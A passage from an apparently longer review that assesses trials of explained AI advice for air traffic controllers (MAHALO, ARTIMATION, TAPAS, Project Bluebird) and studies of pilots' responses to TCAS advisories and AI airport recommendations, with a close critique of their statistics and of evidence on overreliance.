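Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps controllers make better decisions. Four research projects have shown controllers explanations of AI output in simulations, but none tested whether the explanations helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Only MAHALO and ARTIMATION compared displays with different amounts of explanation, and neither reports giving controllers deliberately wrong advice.

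| Trial | Participants | Compared levels of explanation? | Included wrong output? | Measured decisions? | Measured trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 34 controllers (32 analysed) | Yes | None described | Yes | No |
| ARTIMATION | 11 experts, 10 students | Yes | None described | No, only opinions and EEG | Yes, with one question |
| TAPAS | Spanish controllers and flow planners, number not stated | No | Yes, a malfunction | Observed, not scored | Only in discussion |
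| Project Bluebird, think-aloud sessions | Controllers, number not stated | No | Only the agents' own mistakes | No | Only in discussion |
| Project Bluebird, agent assessment | Two agents, graded by instructors | No | Only the agents' own mistakes | Only the agents' decisions | No |

### How MAHALO tested explanations

MAHALO was the largest of these trials and the only one to record in detail what controllers did with each advisory. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, most with well over ten years' experience. They discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

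The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector, and proposed a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals came from three sources:

- *Personal* advisories followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- *Group* advisories came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
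- *Optimised* advisories came from a model that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The display also had three versions. The simplest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a solution-space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also had a short text explaining the solution and giving its target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations twice, once with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and once at 134 degrees.

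Controllers could accept the advisory unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. The researchers recorded this choice, the time it took and how much the controller changed the planned separation. They then paused the simulation and asked controllers how much they agreed with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. Controllers rated their workload at the end of each run.

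This list doesn't include trust, although CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* includes it in the project's research question. The trial can therefore show how explanations affected acceptance and agreement, but not trust.

### More explanation did not help

Explanation had no statistically significant effect on average across the three kinds of advisory. Controllers tended to respond slightly worse to advisories that came with more explanation, which was the opposite of what the researchers had hypothesized.

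The trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers analysed the two countries separately because the software differed between them. A comparison within a group of 18 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. With 14 people, the difference has to be about 0.8 to have the same chance of being detected, and 0.8 is large by convention.

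The finding is also weaker for acceptance than for agreement. The researchers tested acceptance by comparing all nine combinations at once, which can show that some of them differ but not whether explanation is the reason. Their reported follow-up tests compared kinds of advisory at the same level of explanation, so these do not isolate its effect either. The tests for agreement, workload, response time and changes to separation did isolate explanation, and none showed a significant main effect.

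In the Italian runs with the 134-degree conflict, the effect of explanation depended on the kind of advisory, which was the only significant interaction. As the display showed more, agreement with group advisories rose, while agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell (*F* = 3.57, *p* = 0.011). If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 1.1% of the time.

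This interaction may well be due to chance. The researchers had four measures suited to this kind of test, two conflicts and two countries, which makes 16 possible interactions. If explanation had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach *p* = 0.011 is 1 − 0.989¹⁶, or about 16%. There is also no obvious reason why more explanation should make people agree less with their own solutions but more with everyone else's.

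### When the explanation reveals a disagreement

Westin and colleagues found a plausible reason why explanations might lower acceptance. Controllers differed in how much separation they liked to leave, and the fuller displays made it easier to see how much the advisory would leave. If a controller likes to keep crossing aircraft 7 miles apart and the tool aims for 10.5, text that gives the figure makes the difference obvious in a way that a line on the screen doesn't. The controller then trims the turn, and the researchers record that as less than full acceptance.

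To explore this, they divided the controllers in half according to how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advisory. With the fullest explanation, the results for the 134-degree conflict were:

| Country | Optimised advisory aimed for | Median change by controllers with a similar preference | Median change by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 7.7 miles | 0 miles | 2.6 miles |
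| Sweden | 10.5 miles | 1.1 miles | 3.2 miles |

When the display showed more information, controllers whose preferences were close to the advisory tended to respond to it equally well or better. The others tended to change the advisory more and rate it lower, except in the Swedish 134-degree conflict.

This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers divided the controllers after noticing that their preferences seemed to form two clusters, and the gap between the groups was sometimes very small. For the Italian 134-degree conflict, controllers whose preferences were within 1.0 mile of the advisory counted as close, and those more than 1.1 miles away counted as far.

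With seven measures, two conflicts, two countries and three displays, there are 84 possible comparisons between the halves, and about four would be significant by chance. The researchers list eleven significant differences, ten of them in the expected direction. That is more than chance would usually produce, though the measures are related, so they aren't independent evidence. Six of the eleven occurred with the fullest explanation and four with no explanation, so controllers evidently noticed some of the disagreement from the heading line alone.

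Both the advisories and the controllers' changed versions kept the aircraft apart, and a wider margin usually requires a longer detour. Lower acceptance does not mean worse decisions when controllers replace one safe solution with another.

### Did controllers prefer their own solutions?

The kind of advisory had clearer effects than the explanation, but they varied between countries and conflicts:

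| Country and conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No main effect | No main effect |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised |

This is partly because "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, these advisories appeared about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees that left 6.6 to 7.7 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden, they appeared after 96 to 114 seconds and were meant to leave more than 10 miles. Controllers in Sweden may have disliked the late timing or the wide margin, and the trial can't separate the two.

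The personal advisories were the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but 36 per person were too few for stable learning. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to a given conflict and based the personal advisory on those. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the final separation.

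Controllers did not always recognise the personal advisories as their own. In the Italian 68-degree runs, they rated the optimised advisories as closer to their own approach than the personal ones. For some controllers, two kinds of advisory were also nearly the same, which made the comparison even less clear.

The group advisories had a different problem in Sweden, because more than half of the solutions their model had learned from (720 of 1,296) came from Italy. This may help explain why Swedish controllers disliked the group advisory for the 68-degree conflict, though they were happy with the one for the other conflict.

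In the project's advice to designers, Cocchioni and colleagues concluded that tools which match the controller but explain little offered the greatest benefits, and that explanation isn't needed as long as the system is doing the right thing. The results only partly support this, since controllers in one of the four comparisons preferred the optimised advisories. More importantly, controllers have to judge whether the system is doing the right thing, and a trial without wrong advice can't show whether explanations help them do that.

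### Should explanations aim for acceptance?

Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should make controllers more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept poor advice, so researchers have been wrong to look for a general rise in acceptance. What counts as good advice also depends partly on the controller. They propose that explanations should aim to improve controllers' understanding, so that they can judge whether the advice suits the situation. CORDIS gives the hypothetical example of a tool that works badly. If an explanation shows controllers how the tool works, they should accept its advice less often.

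The argument is sound, so there is no reason to treat MAHALO's lower acceptance as a failure. But it doesn't make the result a success, because the controllers' ratings of their understanding didn't clearly improve either. Those ratings had little room to rise. In the Swedish 68-degree runs with the simplest display, the middle half of the scores for personal advisories already lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale.

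A self-rating is also a weak test of understanding, because a controller can feel sure of why the tool chose a left turn and be wrong. A better test would ask the controller to predict what the tool would propose if one aircraft were 40 knots faster. It would be better still to include advisories based on an outdated route or a wrong speed, because understanding should then affect which advisories the controller accepts.

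Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* that a 2025 study by Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues supports the MAHALO team's advice to concentrate explanations on cases where tool and controller disagree. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues found explanations particularly valuable when controllers had to settle a disagreement with the tool or document a decision. When the tool did what controllers expected, explanations were often unnecessary and could overload them.

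In MAHALO, controllers whose preferences differed from the tool's tended to accept fewer of its suggestions as they saw more explanation. An explanation may settle a disagreement by confirming that the controller doesn't want what the tool suggests. Designers who measured success by acceptance would therefore decide to withhold explanations from these controllers, even though they most wanted them.

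Explaining only disagreements also leaves out cases where the controller and the tool make the same mistake. If both misjudge a strong wind, they may propose the same inadequate turn. The controller then gets no explanation, even though seeing the wind the tool assumed could have exposed the error.

### ARTIMATION's three displays

The ARTIMATION team tested explanations with eleven experts and ten students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The tests ran from July to October 2022, according to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*. The experts were mostly instructors, along with former controllers who had moved into research or training, and averaged 15 years of operational experience. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

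Hurter and colleagues compared their plain "black box" display, which shows only the recommended solution, with the heat map of explored paths and the step-by-step storyboard.

Participants watched a 45-second video of traffic containing a conflict. They then studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions about the tool's proposal. After finishing with each display, they rated its usability, their willingness to use it, their trust and its likely effect on their work, all on five-point scales.

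Participants found the plain display more acceptable than the heat map (*p* = 0.033) and the storyboard (*p* < 0.001), and understood its solutions better than the storyboard's (*p* = 0.030). All eleven experts said afterwards that they preferred the plain display, mainly because they could decide faster. They also complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar picture. Six students would choose the plain display for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

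Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The average scores were 2.9 out of 5 for the plain display, 3.2 for the heat map and 3.1 for the storyboard. Participants most wanted to use the plain display but trusted it least, though the difference in trust was small and may be due to chance. The question was whether they "felt confident when using the tool", which could also refer to confidence in their own handling of it. Students trusted the tool more than experts did (*p* = 0.009), whichever display they used.

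In the interviews, experts said they compared the tool's solution with their own and expected theirs to be better. Students tended to treat the two solutions as equals, and more of them doubted their own when the tool disagreed. That doubt could help students catch their own mistakes, but it could be dangerous when the tool was wrong. The trial doesn't establish which would happen more often, because the researchers don't describe having the tool offer deliberately wrong solutions.

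Researchers could have gotten some evidence about decisions by comparing each drawing with the tool's proposal and having experts grade the drawing for safety, but the published results come from ratings, interviews and EEG. Cartocci and colleagues say they can't confirm any improvement in performance because they lack data on speed, accuracy and errors. CORDIS says the project's method reduced training time, but neither of the two papers describes measuring it.

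### Two papers that contradict each other

The later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the heat map. It reports that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than with the plain display (*p* = 0.048), and that their EEG showed lower workload (*p* = 0.034). This analysis does not include the storyboard.

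The two papers almost certainly describe the same sessions. Both have 11 experts with an average age of 41 and 10 students with an average age of 22, with the same age ranges and the same numbers of women. They used the same simulator, algorithm and EEG headset, and the later paper refers readers to the earlier one for details of the interviews. (The earlier paper's abstract swaps the numbers of experts and students, but its main text agrees with the later paper.)

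Both papers base the disputed result on the same two questions: whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. The earlier paper calls the average of the answers "acceptability", while the later one calls it "willingness to use". Participants answered these questions once for each display, so a different choice of traffic scenarios can't explain the contradiction.

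| | 2024 paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Plain, heat map, storyboard | Plain, heat map |
| Preferred display, by the two questions | Plain (*p* = 0.033) | Heat map (*p* = 0.048) |
| Averages given in text or tables | Plain 3.5, heat map 2.45 out of 5 | None |
| Experts' stated preference | Plain, 11 of 11 | Plain |
| EEG measure reported | Acceptance index, no significant difference | Lower workload with heat map; acceptance index, no significant difference |

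The figures in both papers are hard to reconcile with what they describe. Nearly all the averages in the 2024 paper's table are multiples of one-ninth (3.22, 3.78, 2.67), as they would be if nine people had answered, and answers from all 21 participants would rarely produce this pattern. The table may therefore cover only some of the participants, although the statistical tests seem to cover all of them.

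The later paper gives averages only in its charts, but the average difference between the two displays can be roughly calculated from its table of results. With *n* people and two displays, the difference is √(2*S*/*n*), where *S* is the published sum of squares for the display. This gives √(2 × 0.240/21), or about 0.15. On a five-point scale that would be tiny, and the table would imply that participants gave implausibly similar answers. The researchers probably converted the scores to a 0-to-1 scale, on which 0.15 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the original scale.

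The calculation can't show which display scored higher, because a sum of squares is the same in either direction. One of the papers may have the direction wrong. The interviews fit the 2024 version better, at least for the experts. The later paper found no significant difference between experts and students in how the heat map affected willingness, which would suggest that the experts were also more willing to use it. But all eleven experts had said they preferred the plain display, and the later paper also reports that experts favoured it.

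Neither *p* value is strong evidence. The later paper tested the heat map's effect on four outcomes. A common correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, and neither of the paper's two significant results meets the resulting threshold of 0.0125. The 2024 paper's result against the heat map is barely stronger, though its result against the storyboard is much more convincing. The project's data are in a public repository, so other researchers could settle the direction of the effect by recalculating the averages.

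### What lower workload in the EEG could mean

Cartocci and colleagues measured mental effort by the EEG ratio of theta waves at the front of the scalp to alpha waves further back, and it was lower with the heat map. They conclude that the visual explanation clarified the advice and so reduced the effort needed. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper, because that paper reports no EEG measure of workload.

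That is possible, but participants might also have put in less effort because they stopped checking. A green area on a map could reassure someone so much that they stop working out where the aircraft will pass each other. Either would lower the ratio, but clearer advice should improve the detection of errors, whereas less checking should make it worse. The trial included no wrong solutions to detect, so it can't show which of the two happened.

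The effect was also small compared with the differences between people, and the choice of display accounts for about 1.6% of the variation in the index. One display covers part of the screen with colour, which may affect alpha waves for visual reasons unrelated to effort. In interviews, participants suggested the opposite effect, saying that the heat map took longer to analyse in complex conflicts and might increase workload in live use.

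The project also used EEG to estimate acceptance from the difference in alpha waves between the right and left sides of the forehead. Psychologists have linked this difference to a tendency to approach or withdraw from something. In the 2024 paper, the experts' EEG index was higher for the storyboard than for the plain display (*p* = 0.088), although all eleven said they preferred the plain one. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the EEG captured an instinctive reaction and the questionnaire a considered one. A difference of this size in eleven people could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence against their stated preference.

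### TAPAS and a tool that malfunctioned

TAPAS is the only one of these trials reported to have deliberately tested failure. Valle and colleagues ran it with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic provider. Flow planners spent three days with a tool for preventing overloads around Madrid, and controllers spent three days with a conflict tool in two high-altitude sectors. The set-up was realistic in that it used ENAIRE's own control platform, recorded traffic from 2019 and a person playing the pilots, but the controllers worked without a planner colleague.

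The researchers varied how much the software did by itself. At the highest level, it carried out its own solutions and the controller monitored it. (SESAR calls this level 3, but its numbering differs from EASA's.) The software malfunctioned in some of these runs, and each time the controller noticed and took over.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about explanations, because there was no comparison with a display that showed less and the researchers had expected well-trained controllers to notice the failure. The number of runs isn't stated, but even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with controllers missing about a quarter of such failures in the long run. Detecting a malfunctioning system is also a different challenge from detecting a single plausible turn based on a wrong speed.

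The researchers otherwise relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion. Controllers quickly understood the tables of conflicts and proposed clearances, and felt that more explanation would have added little in the time they had. They wanted to see one recommended solution by default, with others available on request. When they disagreed with a clearance, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict, so an acceptance rate from this trial would have included many clearances they disagreed with.

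The flow planners received much more explanation, including arguments for and against each delay. They sometimes found it hard to understand and said they wouldn't consult most of it during operations, though it could help with training and certification. They pointed to CASA, the EUROCONTROL algorithm that already allocates departure delays in Europe. CASA is a black box to them, but they trust it because it solves the problem.

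Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in a system more than they need explanations, and that they gain this trust by using the system and seeing a solution's effect before deciding. The CASA example supports the idea that people can trust a tool on its record alone. However, such trust is only as reliable as the record, and people can't tell from a long record of delays that worked which of tomorrow's delays won't work. The preview of effects that users valued is also close to an explanation, and a controller can check it.

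### Controllers watch Hawk and Falcon

In Project Bluebird's sessions, controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The displays circled the aircraft the agent identified as relevant and, for Falcon, showed its plans. The controllers did not have to accept or reject anything, so the sessions recorded their opinions and reasoning but no decisions. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

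The displays helped controllers find faults, such as Hawk's excessive caution about a slow catch-up, but they weren't always enough to explain what Hawk did. In one case, the controllers couldn't work out why Hawk kept a flight on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own route.

Repeated faults lowered controllers' opinion of an agent. One controller described an "increasing amount of negativity" after the agent again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent even if its behaviour is transparent and safe, because they also expect it to meet professional standards.

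Lower trust was probably the right response here. In a separate assessment, instructors from NATS graded the same agents against the standards for new trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes the examination as three half-hour exercises, each with a written report by an instructor, followed by an overall judgement from a certified assessor:

| Agent and date of test | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
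|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed, because a candidate has to be satisfactory in every area. Hawk improved after its developers used the instructors' comments to revise its rules, for example by making it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

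Both the controllers' doubts and the assessors' grades indicate that the agents had real weaknesses. But there were no sessions without the circles and plans for comparison, so this doesn't show that the displays caused the doubts. Experienced controllers might have reached the same opinion from the aircraft's movements alone. The controllers in the think-aloud sessions may also have seen different versions of the agents from those the instructors graded.

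### What counts as wrong advice?

The assessment is relevant to testing explanations with wrong advice, although it did not test explanations itself. Both agents kept aircraft properly separated but were still graded unsatisfactory for safety. Instructors expect a controller to *ensure* separation, which means issuing clearances that stay safe even if the controller gives no further instruction, the pilot responds slowly or the wind changes. For example, if one aircraft is climbing towards another's level, the controller first clears it only to 1,000 feet below that level.

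An assessor recorded one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation, although no two aircraft came too close. A researcher who counted an advisory as right whenever the aircraft stayed 5 miles apart would have scored all seven as right, and a controller who rejected them would have appeared to rely too little on the tool.

Expert grading would avoid this mistake but introduce some uncertainty. To check the consistency of the grades, the researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and was about as good for the agents as for the trainees. The instructors agreed far more than they would have by chance, but they could still disagree about individual runs, and presumably about individual clearances. A trial of explanations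 could therefore use several graders and keep only the advisories on which nearly all of them agree.

### Newer tools and digital towers

European researchers are still testing such tools. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a validation session at ENAC for a digital assistant that helps controllers resolve conflicts as new kinds of aircraft enter the airspace. TRUSTY, a European project that partly funded the later ARTIMATION paper, is about digital towers, where controllers watch a runway through cameras instead of windows.

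Findings from the four earlier projects may not apply to towers, because all their trials involved en-route control or flow planning. ARTIMATION's participants had at least 30 seconds to study a single solution, with no other traffic to manage and no pilots calling. A tower controller may have only a few seconds before the next landing clearance. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that coloured alerts or a few simple graphics might suit a busy tower better than a heat map, but their experiment tested only the heat map.

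## How do pilots respond to automated advice and its explanation?

For decades, airline pilots have received urgent automated instructions from the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), often with even less time to react than a tower controller has. TCAS isn't AI, but no other cockpit tool has such a long record of giving pilots instructions to act on within seconds, and pilots have not always followed them.

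### What a resolution advisory demands

TCAS works independently of the controller by exchanging signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. If another aircraft might become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for that aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", and the display shows which vertical speeds to avoid and which to fly. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

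Pilots have 5 seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory and 2.5 seconds for any that follow, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). They must comply even if they can see the other aircraft. The main exceptions are stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings, which take priority.

The TCAS display marks the threatening aircraft with a red square but doesn't show why the system chose a climb over a descent. EUROCONTROL describes one instruction whose wording misled pilots. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was once the most common advisory and always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but many pilots did the opposite. The designers replaced it with "Level off, level off".

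### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at the same level over Überlingen, Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seconds later, TCAS instructed that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided.

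MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the BFU concluded the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The BFU also noted that the pilot's guide to TCAS called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean the controller's instructions took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators found the international rules ambiguous too.

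The Tupolev crew's decision is therefore weak evidence that they distrusted TCAS. They had two contradictory instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. Knowing that TCAS had told the other aircraft to descend might have helped them, but they would have had only seconds to take this in.

Four months after the collision, the European safety leaflet *Inappropriate Response to RAs Seriously Degrades ACAS Safety Benefits* (EATMP, 2002) told pilots to follow resolution advisories (RAs) and controllers not to try to change the path of an aircraft responding to one. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave RAs priority over controllers' instructions.

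### How often do pilots comply?

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, and judged pilots' responses by two methods. A summary on SKYbrary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, gives the overall results:

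| | Strict method | Method that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Flown as required after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Flown as required after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The strict method is based only on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending at the required rate. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb at 1,500. The standard assumption is that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. After 8 seconds, the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet per minute. It reaches the required climb after just over 12 seconds. The strict method therefore records an opposite response even though the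 pilot's reaction matches the standard assumption exactly.

This probably explains most of the 34%. The international federations of pilots and controllers nevertheless told their members in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of the advisories led to manoeuvres in the opposite direction. But even by the more lenient method, pilots flew only about 55% of the advisories as required.

Airline pilots generally did better than military, cargo and business-jet pilots. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft. Newer figures may come from the airlines' own flight data. IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* says the airline association has added the more lenient method to a platform where airlines compare their results.

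### Why do pilots depart from advisories?

Radar data can't show what the pilots were thinking, but EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots about this in its 2017 study. Of the 3,800 who responded, 1,387 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that pilots had not followed, or not precisely followed, about 11% of advisories. That is much lower than the radar study suggests, perhaps because a pilot who climbs too gently may believe they have complied. Pilots may also be reluctant to report breaking a rule.

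Of the 131 who gave a reason, 59 (45%) had seen the other aircraft and relied on their own judgement to avoid it. Another 20 (15%) said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 14 (11%) were close to the ground. Only six (5%) said they did not trust TCAS, and five (4%) had received a contradictory instruction from a controller.

These answers suggest that pilots often ignored advisories because they trusted their own eyes more, not because they thought TCAS was unreliable. Pilots could easily be wrong about what they saw. EUROCONTROL points out that a pilot is unlikely to work out in time whether the aircraft in view triggered the advisory, or where it is going. The traffic display is only a rough guide, since at a typical scale it can be off by about a mile in distance and 10 degrees in direction.

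### Trust before the emergency

Pilots can't read and weigh reasons in five seconds, so they need to decide beforehand to follow a resolution advisory. They can't learn this mainly from experience, because these advisories are rare. One European short-haul airline recorded about one every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

Training and rules have to make up for this. In the EUROCONTROL survey, 54% of pilots who described an advisory they had followed said their simulator sessions included unannounced advisories, compared with 42% of those who described one they had not followed. EUROCONTROL concluded that surprise in training prepares pilots better. Another possible explanation is that airlines with surprise exercises also train their pilots better in other ways.

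Under the rule, pilots must follow TCAS advisories without judging whether each one is right. This makes sense because pilots can rarely make a better judgement in the time available, and because ignoring an advisory can make the other crew's manoeuvre ineffective. The exceptions are dangers that another cockpit warning can identify immediately. The same rule would be a poor one for an ordinary advisory tool, since it guarantees overreliance whenever the tool is wrong.

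Some Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the advisory. This removes the delay in the pilot's response, but the crew still has to monitor the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL's study also describes ACAS X, a successor to TCAS that looks up its advisories in a large numerical table. Engineers optimise the table in advance with a statistical model of air traffic. The logic of ACAS X is harder to read than a set of rules, but pilots would not have time to read either during an emergency.

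### Recommending an airport or supporting the decision

When pilots can't reach their destination, they usually have minutes, and sometimes much longer, to choose another airport. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways for a system to help them. One is to recommend an airport once an emergency occurs, which may lead pilots to start from that answer and look for objections. The other is to point out limitations at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that pilots already have a plan when something goes wrong.

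The researchers recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew three scenarios alone in a simulator, with a tablet that showed a map and a table of airports. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

| Version | Before the emergency | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | Plain table |
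| Recommendation | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with limitations highlighted |
| Continuous support | Limitations highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendation |
| Combined | Limitations highlighted | Recommendations and highlights |

The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand, but it combined so many criteria that pilots would still have found it hard to work out exactly why it favoured an airport.

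Only one scenario tested overreliance effectively. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system didn't consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. The pilots decided as follows:

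| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The rows don't always add up to eight because some pilots preferred Berlin for other reasons and never discussed traffic.

The difference between the recommendation and basic versions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02, in a test only for an increase in overreliance), but the usual correction for making three such comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. The estimate that recommendations made the error six times as likely is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39.

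There is even less evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Fisher's exact test comparing the six errors with the four gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.6, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The trial gives some reason to think that recommendations cause overreliance, but it can't establish which kind of AI support causes less.

All three AI versions highlighted slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look more at Hanover. The highlights were meant to make the system's evaluation transparent, but they may have steered some pilots towards the wrong airport. Because the basic version had neither highlights nor recommendations, the trial can't separate their effects.

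### Did recommendations save time?

Pilots weren't clearly faster with recommendations than with continuous support in any scenario. After an engine failure, they took longest with the basic version. On average, they were 85 seconds faster with the recommendation version, 99 with continuous support and 119 with the combined version, though the 85-second difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.066).

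When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (*p* = 0.073). Many had already picked Casablanca as the place to land in an urgent case, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it first. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, pilots took about equally long with either version.

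Zhang and colleagues started timing when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support had therefore done some of their thinking before the timing began. Allowing this early thinking is the purpose of continuous support and an advantage in an emergency, but it doesn't mean that the pilots needed less thinking overall.

Advance planning helped less when the situation changed. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had moved by the time they finished. Before the Hamburg closure, most had prepared for an urgent landing, not an unhurried choice among airports near the destination.

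### What pilots wanted to know

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the basic version offered without any AI. 17 pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle, but seven stressed that these had to make sense.

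Pilots asked more about what the AI's figures meant than about how it worked. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel shown for an airport included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. A precise definition next to each figure would have answered the most common question, unlike a bar chart of the most influential criteria.

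Some pilots also wanted to change the criteria. One relaxed them to try to get the system to recommend his preferred airport. When it still didn't, he reconsidered his choice, so the recommendation was useful to him even though he had disagreed with it.

### AI assistants in the cockpit

Pilots' stated views of advice can differ from how they act on it. Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues discussed the heart-attack scenario with four other pilots, who said they would avoid Casablanca and fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. Many would have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

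Interviews are better for finding out what pilots want from an assistant than for predicting how much they will rely on it. AIhub's *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit* (2021) describes an Australian project that interviewed dozens of pilots about digital voice assistants.

European projects have moved on to prototypes and experiments. HAIKU, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025, included two cockpit assistants among its six applications, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. One supports pilots startled by a sudden event, and the other helps them replan a route. The project's results on CORDIS list the startle assistant as a low-fidelity prototype. Trials of an early mock-up can help improve a design, but they are probably weak evidence of how pilots would rely on the finished product.

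The JARVIS project, which built the controllers' assistant tested in Toulouse, has also built one that helps flight crews follow controllers' instructions and clearances. The German aerospace centre (DLR, 2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affects workload and situation awareness, and how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

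DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports the first crewed test flights of a digital co-pilot from DARWIN, another European project. The flights included simulated emergencies. They were a technical success, but that isn't evidence that pilots trust the assistant appropriately.

### Which findings apply to controllers?

Pilots and controllers both work under pressure and rely heavily on training, but the decisions in these studies differ in important ways:

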